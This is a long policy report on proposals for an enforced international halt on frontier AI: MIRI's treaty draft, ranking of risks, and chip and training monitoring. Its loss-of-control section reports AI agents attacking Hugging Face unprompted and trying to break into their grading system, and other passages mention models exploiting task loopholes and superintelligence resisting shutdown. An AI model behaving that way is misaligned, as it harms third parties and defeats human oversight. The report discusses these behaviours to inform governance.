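# An enforced global halt on AI development as a remedy for every source of AI risk

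## What an enforced global halt is and which dangers it is meant to prevent

An enforced global halt on AI development (the halt) would be an international ban on building more capable general-purpose AI. It would bind all countries and be enforced through inspections and penalties. No government has adopted one. Its supporters mainly want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at all strategically important tasks) before people know how to make it safe.

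*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the idea its fullest definition. It describes a "coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium" on dangerous AI that would last until the technical problems have robust solutions, possibly for decades. The moratorium would apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art, and could cover their use as well as their training. However, a later MIRI draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would let people keep using existing systems and continue work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

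The details of the definition matter because people arguing about stopping AI have often meant different things. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on whether to "pause" AI. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but that they disagreed about what "pause" meant. Some meant a break of a few months for the leading companies, others a wait until a regulator was ready, and others a total stop. David Manheim, a participant, concluded afterwards that many opponents had argued against something the supporters never proposed.

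### Three things that are not the halt

A company that stops voluntarily can start again when it likes, and its competitors need not follow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But the plan they endorsed is not a halt, because pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The rest of the plan depends on other companies and on governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles as competition, the profit motive and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China.

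A halt in one country is legally binding only within that country's borders. For example, the bill that the American legislators Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence in the United States and stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human abilities across many tasks. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence elsewhere, which implies that a national law is not enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the stop elsewhere, the next developer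 would probably catch up in a couple of years. Barnett and Scher think a national halt could be a useful first step, because it would allow time for negotiation and show other governments that the United States was serious, but they do not expect it to last.

The halt also differs from an off switch, Barnett and Scher's name for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if governments decide to. Building one would mean finding the chips that AI runs on, giving some authority the legal power to shut a project down, and settling who gives the order. Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates. Governments could build the off switch and never use it, or use it only against a single dangerous system. Barnett and Scher make it their main request because they see too little political will for a halt today,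 and they hope people who do not share their fears about misalignment will support it. The objection that a halt would delay new medicines does not apply to an unused off switch, but concerns about governments monitoring the world's computers apply as soon as the monitoring begins.

### Four routes to catastrophe

Barnett and Scher name four risk sources, or routes by which AI could cause catastrophe: loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in.

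Loss of control means that misaligned AI, which has goals its developers did not intend, takes away humanity's power to shape its own future. A small-scale example of the behaviour behind this fear occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was slight, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Scher and colleagues think that AI which escaped control would plausibly cause human extinction, either to stop people from building rival AIs or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

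Misuse means people using AI to cause great harm. The standard example is a terrorist with no laboratory experience who makes a dangerous virus with step-by-step help from an AI system.

The race to build superintelligence could itself lead to war. Barnett and Scher think that if China learned the United States was close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate every other country, China might threaten war rather than wait.

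Lock-in means that a harmful political order, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent. Scher and colleagues expect that, as things stand, a private company would build the first superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. If it obeyed them, they could use it for surveillance, propaganda and policing on a scale no past dictator could, and they might be impossible to remove.

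Misuse, war and lock-in can all happen with AI that does exactly what its users want, while loss of control requires the AI to be misaligned. A technical breakthrough that made AI perfectly obedient would therefore prevent loss of control, but it would not stop terrorists, arms races or would-be dictators, and it could make them more dangerous.

### Why people rank the dangers

Most people who take these dangers seriously still rank them, because the usual remedies conflict. People who mainly fear misuse want to restrict access by keeping the leading models under strong security and not releasing dangerous ones for download. People who mainly fear a rival state want their own side to build advanced AI first. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a proposed ban on superintelligence and warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage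 to China". People who mainly fear misalignment want to stop, and the prospect of China winning does little to change their minds. Barnett and Scher argue that it makes little difference who builds a misaligned superintelligence.

A remedy for one danger can also make another worse. Racing leaves less time to find out whether a system is safe, and restricting access leaves powerful AI in fewer hands. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, considered centralised power the biggest threat from AI. He therefore opposed rules that would favour a few supposedly safer companies and wanted small laboratories to be able to catch up.

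In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to model the conflict between fear of a rival and fear of misalignment. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to stop. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and can be greater than 1. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

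Some arithmetic, much cruder than the full model, shows how the ranking determines the choice. Suppose two equally matched states each have an even chance of eventually winning if both stop, while a state that races alone is sure to win unless catastrophe comes first. With W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, a joint stop is worth 0.5 to each state and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is the better choice if C is below about 2.3, so a government will break the joint stop unless it thinks losing control is more than twice as bad as winning is good. If losing is less bad, say W = 0.7, the joint stop is worth 0.65 and the threshold drops to about 1.3.

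The full model also allows for one state being ahead and for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues find four kinds of outcome. When both governments fear loss of control enough, both stop. When both fear it too little, they race, even if they know that the race may end in ruin. Two outcomes fall in between. In one, each government would prefer a joint stop but needs to trust the other. In the other, the leader stops and the laggard races to overtake it. The outcome depends on how much governments fear loss of control, and Roussel and colleagues think this fear is rising. However, their 15 per cent figure comes from expert surveys that they admit are very uncertain, and two of the seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model is better evidence of how the choice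 depends on the ranking than of what any government will choose.

### Alignment pessimists

The people most committed to a halt are alignment pessimists, who think superintelligence built with present methods would very probably be misaligned and disastrous. The best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

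In their view, a modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that programmers write line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, or even trillions, until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals off those numbers or type in better ones. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to prevent, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks. Pessimists expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI has become too capable for humanity to recover from a mistake, and they think a solution may take decades.

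Many people worry about AI without being pessimists in this sense. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Manheim similarly concluded from the 2023 debate that the two sides mostly disagreed about predictions and much less about values.

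### From the open letter to a draft treaty

The first widely noticed call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to voluntarily stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not act quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The companies did not stop. Even among people who wanted to slow AI down, the six-month pause had few supporters, and the organisers of a debate later that year could not find anyone to defend it. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big models, and chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when it ended.

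Two months after the letter, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not propose any way to reduce that risk.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should lift only once most scientists agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The demand no longer had a fixed term or appealed to companies' goodwill. Almost 65,000 people signed within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the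 count later passed 134,000. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Donald Trump aide Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Such a wide coalition was possible partly because the text is so short. It names no countries, inspectors or penalties, and its signatories did not all read it the same way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A signature on the Statement is therefore weak evidence of support for an enforced global halt.

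Scher and colleagues proposed the missing enforcement mechanisms in a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of AI training runs, tracks AI chips, restricts some research, and can act against countries outside it. They concede that the political will to sign the agreement does not yet exist.

Although fear of misalignment is their own main reason for a halt, Barnett and Scher argue that a halt would also reduce the danger from misuse and geopolitical conflict, so people with quite different fears could support it. The ranking of dangers may still matter, because they judge that under a halt the risk from loss of control, misuse and war would be low, but the risk of lock-in would be middling. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would itself hold a great deal of power, so enforcing a halt might create a danger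 of its own.

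## The case for a halt, and why it does not depend on ranking the dangers

Supporters of a halt make two different arguments. Alignment pessimists argue that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so the other dangers hardly matter. The one-remedy argument is that a halt reduces all the dangers at once, because nobody can misuse, fight over or monopolise a superintelligence that does not exist. This argument makes no claim about misalignment, so someone can accept it while entirely rejecting the pessimists' argument.

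### Why pessimists think it does not matter who builds it

The warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website). Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the winner of an AI race would end up with something worth having, which most arguments for racing assume. If nobody can make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, an American superintelligence is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

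Other supporters make the point by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, describes nuclear weapons as tools that people control, but expects superintelligent systems to be agents with their own objectives. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that no country has an interest in anyone building them, "including itself". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, agrees in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), an essay for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Browne points out that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne writes that leading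 scientists are warning of the opposite with superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre makes a similar comparison in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, writing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability at all cognitive tasks, would be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting".

Miotti adds that solving alignment once would not be enough, because nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. On this view, the danger depends on the least careful developer, so the precautions of the most careful ones give little protection.

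If governments believed all this, they would have little reason to cheat on a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI development as "a race to suicide". They note that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. They concede that a government might gamble if it thought superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, but a government's decision would depend on the odds its leaders believe.

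Someone can ignore the dangers that come from people only if a superintelligence is very likely to be misaligned and kill everyone. Let p be the chance of that outcome, and let q be the chance that, if it does not happen, people cause a catastrophe with the superintelligence through misuse, war or lock-in. The total chance of catastrophe is p + (1 − p)q. To illustrate, suppose q is 50 per cent. If p is 95 per cent, the total is 97.5 per cent, and removing every danger that comes from people lowers it only to 95. If p is 5 per cent, the total is 52.5 per cent, and removing those same dangers lowers it to 5.

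Scher and colleagues also argue that even a p of "only" 10 per cent would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. That is a good reason to want a halt. However, with p at 10 per cent and q still at 50, dangers from people make up 45 of the 55 percentage points of risk, so we cannot conclude that they hardly count. A 10 per cent risk also gives less assurance that governments would keep to a ban, since it is much closer to the odds on which Yudkowsky and Soares think some government might gamble.

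The value of p is disputed. A review in Lawfare, a website on national security law, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The thesis needs the pessimistic answer to all three. If each of those answers had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, p would be about 51 per cent. That would be alarming, but still low enough for the other dangers to matter a good deal.

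### What Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence, with monitoring and enforcement. A ban with gaps would not help much if any group anywhere could cause the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want controls on advanced AI chips, including limits on how many an individual can own, and a ban on some research. According to the book's accompanying Q&A, the research ban is needed because further breakthroughs might make it practically impossible to stop people from building superintelligence.

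They accept that enforcement might require force. If a country continued development despite international pressure, they think limited military action could be justified, or even war if that country chose to escalate. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. They do not expect monitoring to work forever. But the world has gone eighty years since the atomic bomb without a large nuclear war, and they think a similar period without superintelligence might be long enough to find a way out, such as making people smarter so that they can solve alignment.

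Many people who worry about AI disagree about whose values it should follow if alignment worked. Yudkowsky and Soares call the question thorny but say that development has to stop whatever the answer is. They think the dispute can wait because nobody could currently control a superintelligence.

Miotti's proposal is milder. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Members would respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation, and Miotti does not mention military force. In a second article three months later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The ban would have to be international because, as ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* points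 out, leading Chinese companies such as Alibaba are also trying to build superintelligence. A ban on new American data centres would restrict only one of the inputs to AI development, and only in the United States.

Miotti asks governments to prohibit superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would halt AI development much earlier, before anyone creates a system that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. The case for halting all frontier AI therefore needs an extra premise, that nobody can safely approach the limit and stop just short of it. Scher and colleagues argue for caution because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous.

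### The one-remedy argument

Scher and colleagues rank misalignment first. Most of the large dangers they list come from AI as an increasingly capable tool, and include economic upheaval, wars, cyberattacks, biological weapons and police states. These dangers could lead to unprecedented catastrophes, but Scher and colleagues write that humanity "can probably survive them". They consider AI that takes power for itself a greater and more irreversible danger, and a halt the only acceptable protection against it. The same ranking appears in their draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the preamble states that the treaty's primary purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence.

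People can reasonably object to this ranking, because a global dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be as permanent as extinction, even though it would leave humanity alive. But Scher and colleagues' case for a halt does not depend on the ranking. They argue that a halt would also be "an effective tool" against conflict between states, mass unemployment and misuse, so people may support it "even if they are not concerned with misalignment".

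The argument has two cases. A superintelligence either disobeys the people in charge of it, which threatens loss of control, or obeys them, which leaves the risks of misuse, war and lock-in. A halt prevents both cases, so there is no need to know which is more likely. But a halt also prevents superintelligence from obeying people who use it well, and the argument gives no reason to think that outcome unlikely.

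Barnett and Scher add that the dangers share several causes. Racing sets countries against each other and leaves less time for safety work. The spread of powerful AI to more people makes misuse easier. It also makes loss of control more likely, because every additional group that can do frontier research has to agree to stop. New AI-designed weapons might undermine nuclear deterrence. A halt would weaken all these causes, so its supporters expect one policy to help with such different problems.

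The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing AI, which terrorists could still misuse, so a halt mostly stops that danger from growing. On war, MIRI warns that governments that understood the threat might attack a country close to superintelligence. The draft treaty is meant to give them better options, including inspections, a procedure for settling disputes, and twelve months' notice before any member can leave. On lock-in, Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the risk is smaller than on the current course.

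Some people who worry about superintelligence hardly worry about rogue AI. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is "the raw power ASI will confer", together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find rogue AI implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the whole danger. He also thinks that much alignment research, though well meant, brings catastrophic capabilities closer. Anyone who agrees has a reason to oppose building superintelligence even if alignment turns out to be easy.

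Senator Bernie Sanders, co-author of the American bill to ban superintelligence, worries about both kinds of danger. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) places him among the "doomers", who fear a literal apocalypse. It also quotes him as saying that humanity's future must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", a complaint that would still apply if their AI were perfectly obedient.

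Yudkowsky and Soares also want a large coalition. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, also from the supplement to the book, they ask campaigners not to tie a ban to disputes about AI art, drone warfare or self-driving cars. Their model is the Cold War, when East and West saw each other as a terrible threat but treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat. This allowed them to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Members of this coalition can disagree about almost everything else but need to believe that superintelligence might go rogue, while the one-remedy argument can also reach people who think that is science fiction.

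### Four ways the world could respond

Whether a halt covers every danger depends on what would happen without one. Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three alternatives and rate each scenario as low, mid or high on each of the four dangers.

In a US national project, the American government would direct the country's AI development and try to build superintelligence before its rivals. It would hope to gain a military lead large enough to control AI everywhere else. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low, because a central project could impose safeguards and keep the technology out of other hands. They rate the other risks as high, because a race leaves little time for safety, rivals might attack, and success would give one government power over all the others. They also list ways the project could fail outright. For example, even a superintelligence might not be able to prevent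 nuclear retaliation, in which case the United States would have taken all the risks without gaining control.

Light regulation leaves private companies in charge, as they were when Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high because spies could steal powerful models, companies could release them openly, and some weapons, especially biological ones, are easier to use than to defend against. Other researchers have argued that many competing companies would at least spread power more evenly. Barnett and Scher think the net effect on lock-in is unclear and rate that risk as medium. They expected governments to become more involved once AI affected national security, and Miotti's account of 2026 supports this. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models. It later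 used export controls to bar foreigners from using Mythos and Fable 5, a scaled-back version for the public.

Under mutual sabotage, the great powers would threaten to damage each other's AI projects, and the fear of sabotage would slow progress. Projects would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, but open enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Each government would also have to be able to act before a rival gained a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, because sabotage could escalate, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

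Lock-in is the halt's one weak point, and Barnett and Scher admit that central control of compute creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. But they expect less danger from a treaty that applies the same rules to every member than from a halt imposed by whichever country won the AI race.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
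| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

### Why the halt comes out ahead under any ranking

On these ratings, no other scenario has a lower rating than the halt for any danger. The halt has the lowest rating for loss of control and for war. It ties with the national project and mutual sabotage for the lowest rating on misuse, and with light regulation and mutual sabotage for the lowest rating on lock-in.

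It follows that the halt does at least as well as every rival, however much weight someone gives to each danger. To see why, turn the ratings into numbers, with higher numbers for worse ratings. Call the halt's ratings h₁ to h₄ and a rival's ratings r₁ to r₄. Let w₁ to w₄ be the weights, none of them negative. The rival's weighted total minus the halt's is:

w₁(r₁ − h₁) + w₂(r₂ − h₂) + w₃(r₃ − h₃) + w₄(r₄ − h₄)

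The halt's rating is never higher than the rival's, so every bracket is at least zero. The weights are also at least zero, so the weighted sum of the brackets is too. This means the rival's total is never lower than the halt's.

For example, let low be 1, mid 2 and high 3, with lower totals being better, and give each person ten points of concern to distribute. An alignment pessimist might put seven on loss of control and one on each of the others. The halt then scores 7 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 11. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship might instead put seven on lock-in and one on each of the others, and the halt then scores 17.

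| Scenario | Mainly fears loss of control | Mainly fears lock-in |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halt | 11 | 17 |
| US national project | 28 | 28 |
| Light regulation | 28 | 22 |
| Mutual sabotage | 20 | 20 |

Both people prefer the halt, although they have almost opposite priorities. The result is the same for any numbers, as long as low is below mid and mid is below high. "High" could be 100 instead of 3, or the numbers could differ from one danger to another.

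The halt beats all three rivals for anyone who gives any weight to loss of control or war. Someone who cares only about misuse and lock-in should be indifferent between a halt and mutual sabotage, because the two have the same ratings on both dangers. The halt leads the next best scenario by 9 points for the pessimist, but by only 3 for the person who fears dictatorship. Raising the halt's lock-in rating to high would add 7 points to that person's risk score for it, putting it behind both mutual sabotage and light regulation.

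### What the result assumes

The proof is valid, but it cannot be more reliable than the ratings. Barnett and Scher say these are their own analysis, based mainly on the general descriptions of the scenarios. They did not calculate probabilities or survey other experts for the table, and they already favoured a halt. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would not rate loss of control as high under light regulation. The halt would still rank best as long as no other scenario had a lower rating for any danger, but its advantage would shrink. The three broad categories can also hide large differences. "Mid" covers the power of both an international inspectorate and a few AI companies, which could be very unequal.

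Barnett and Scher also rate a halt on the assumption that it succeeds. They list "difficult to implement" among its disadvantages, but their ratings don't include the chance that it collapses or that some country secretly breaks it. They seem to judge the national project more harshly, since its high rating for loss of control reflects the chance that it fails to align its AI, while the halt's low rating is based on countries complying. A fairer comparison would include the chance of failure in both cases.

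The table has no column for lost benefits, though Barnett and Scher mention slower benefits as another disadvantage of a halt. Such a column would probably show the halt as the worst of the four options. The halt would then no longer be best or joint best in every column, and the choice would again depend on how the columns are weighted. Lost benefits are a bigger problem for AI than for most technologies that governments have restricted. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as partial precedents. But they acknowledge that governments in such cases often gave up little of immediate value, while AI will probably bring large economic and military gains before the point at which progress has to stop.

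Finally, the argument compares the halt with only three alternatives. It does not separately consider a verified slowdown, an inspected agreement that lets AI development continue at a limited pace. Barnett and Scher discuss a similar arrangement as one way that light regulation might end, with the United States and China slowly improving their AI while watching each other. They object that it would be safe only if alignment were manageable. They also think that nobody can yet write a rule that bans misaligned AI while allowing other progress, because current methods cannot reliably tell the two apart. These objections may be right, but they depend on how hard alignment is, a question the one-remedy argument was supposed to avoid.

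### Why sceptics about misalignment might want an off switch

Some people with these doubts will not support a halt but might still agree to prepare for one. Barnett and Scher point out that people could build an off switch without first agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

The off switch could also have levels that stop different activities for different lengths of time. A government worried about terrorists might shut down a service that helps people make biological weapons and leave other AI alone. The same ability to find and inspect AI projects would help governments detect unauthorised use and keep dangerous systems from spreading. These measures would be useful even if AI had no goals of its own.

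Even to win the AI race, the United States would have to control exports of AI chips, protect its models and research secrets from theft, and know what its rivals can do. Barnett and Scher point out that these measures would also make a later halt easier. A national project might help too, because it could leave fewer American developers to stop. The government could then change course if it found evidence that its strategy was too dangerous.

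The argument for building the off switch now is that it may be much harder to build later. Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips, and warns that within a few years superintelligence might require too few resources to monitor. Terrorists and other small groups might eventually be able to build superintelligence too. If sceptics wait for convincing evidence of misalignment, governments may no longer be able to act on it. As with insurance, a person who sees only a 5 per cent chance of needing the off switch should still be willing to accept drawbacks of up to a twentieth of the harm it would prevent.

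The off switch also has drawbacks beyond its financial cost. Barnett and Scher accept that false alarms could be expensive and that someone might abuse the switch for authoritarian ends. They think careful design and shared control can reduce the danger of abuse, but they leave open how to prevent an illegitimate seizure of power. They also mention that hackers or a misaligned AI might use the switch to shut down other AI systems. A sceptic who mainly fears concentrated power could reasonably decide that these risks outweigh the protection the switch offers.

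Sceptics who want an off switch may want a more limited one than MIRI does. Terrorism and emergencies are good reasons to be able to shut down a particular system quickly, but a sceptic could agree to all the emergency powers and still refuse to build the capacity for a halt that lasts decades. Barnett and Scher observe that many people already support emergency measures, but they consider these insufficient and call the capacity for a sustained, long-term halt "key to the Off Switch's success". Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that countries might prefer to begin with smaller steps that do not yet shut down AI research.

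## How compliance would be monitored

Governments that agreed to a halt would want to verify that the others were complying. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues focuses on AI chips because frontier AI development requires thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and very few companies can make them.

Suppose that an American company called Larkfield sells a chatbot that it trained before the agreement. It owns 20,000 chips in a data centre in Ohio and another 64 at its head office. Each is as powerful as an H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity. Larkfield wants to train a better chatbot and is also developing an AI system that reads medical scans.

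### What the company may train

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP of total compute. It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires neither for smaller runs. The ban starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have released many of those models for download, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments could still prevent major upgrades.

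These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by then between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute. The low figure leaves some margin for better training methods that get more capability from the same compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight other proposals. Two of them, Aguirre's and one by Miotti and co-authors, would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher.

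Larkfield therefore cannot train its new chatbot. Its data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, so occasional visits would not be enough to enforce the ban.

Suppose training the medical system takes 10²³ FLOP. Before training starts, the developer must give all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, an international agency that the agreement would create. The agency's staff may examine the data under supervision but may not take it away. Inspectors at the data centre, representing the United States and China, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

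The agency could also make an exception for medical technology. Larkfield might then be able to count on approval, or even get permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

### Where the chips must go

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

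The size limit follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a well-run training job, so 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore do a good deal of permitted work, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

Larkfield still owns its data centre, which can stay where it is. The 64 chips at head office would have to move to a monitored facility, where Larkfield's staff could use them remotely. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the American government must find all such clusters in the country and give the agency a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before Larkfield moves any chips, the agency must receive 14 days' notice and approve the transfer. Broken chips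 count as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction.

Governments would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and informants to find undeclared chips. Under the timetable in the draft's appendix, they would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement's own 120-day deadline.

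New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow every AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Larkfield could still buy new chips, but buyers in countries outside the agreement normally could not. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this plan. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

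### What inspectors would look for

Larkfield may keep selling its old chatbot, so inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). Inspectors would be on site continuously at first, helped by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Larkfield would declare what its chips were doing, and the agency could rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results matched. Such close supervision has precedents, such as the two resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator keeps at every commercial nuclear power plant.

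Another method is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 techniques, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so slower connections would make large training runs impractical but let chatbots keep working.

If none of this gives enough assurance, Larkfield must turn its chips off and let inspectors check that they stay off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls this a last resort because it would eliminate the economic benefits of running AI. Larkfield could lose its main business without breaking any rule, because verification technology was not good enough. Military and intelligence data centres might have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might think this unfair.

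The draft mostly leaves inference alone because, in August 2025, it was not clear that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption has since weakened. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If Larkfield's chatbot could do such research, inspectors would need to know what people were using it for as well as whether Larkfield was training a new model, and monitoring use would be much harder. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that its owner could probably never prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

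### How governments would check research

Better training methods can make up for having fewer chips, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training it outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and could revise those decisions as the field developed. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

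Larkfield would have to close its team working on more efficient training, even if every experiment stayed below 10²² FLOP. The medical team could carry on, as long as its work did not also advance general-purpose AI.

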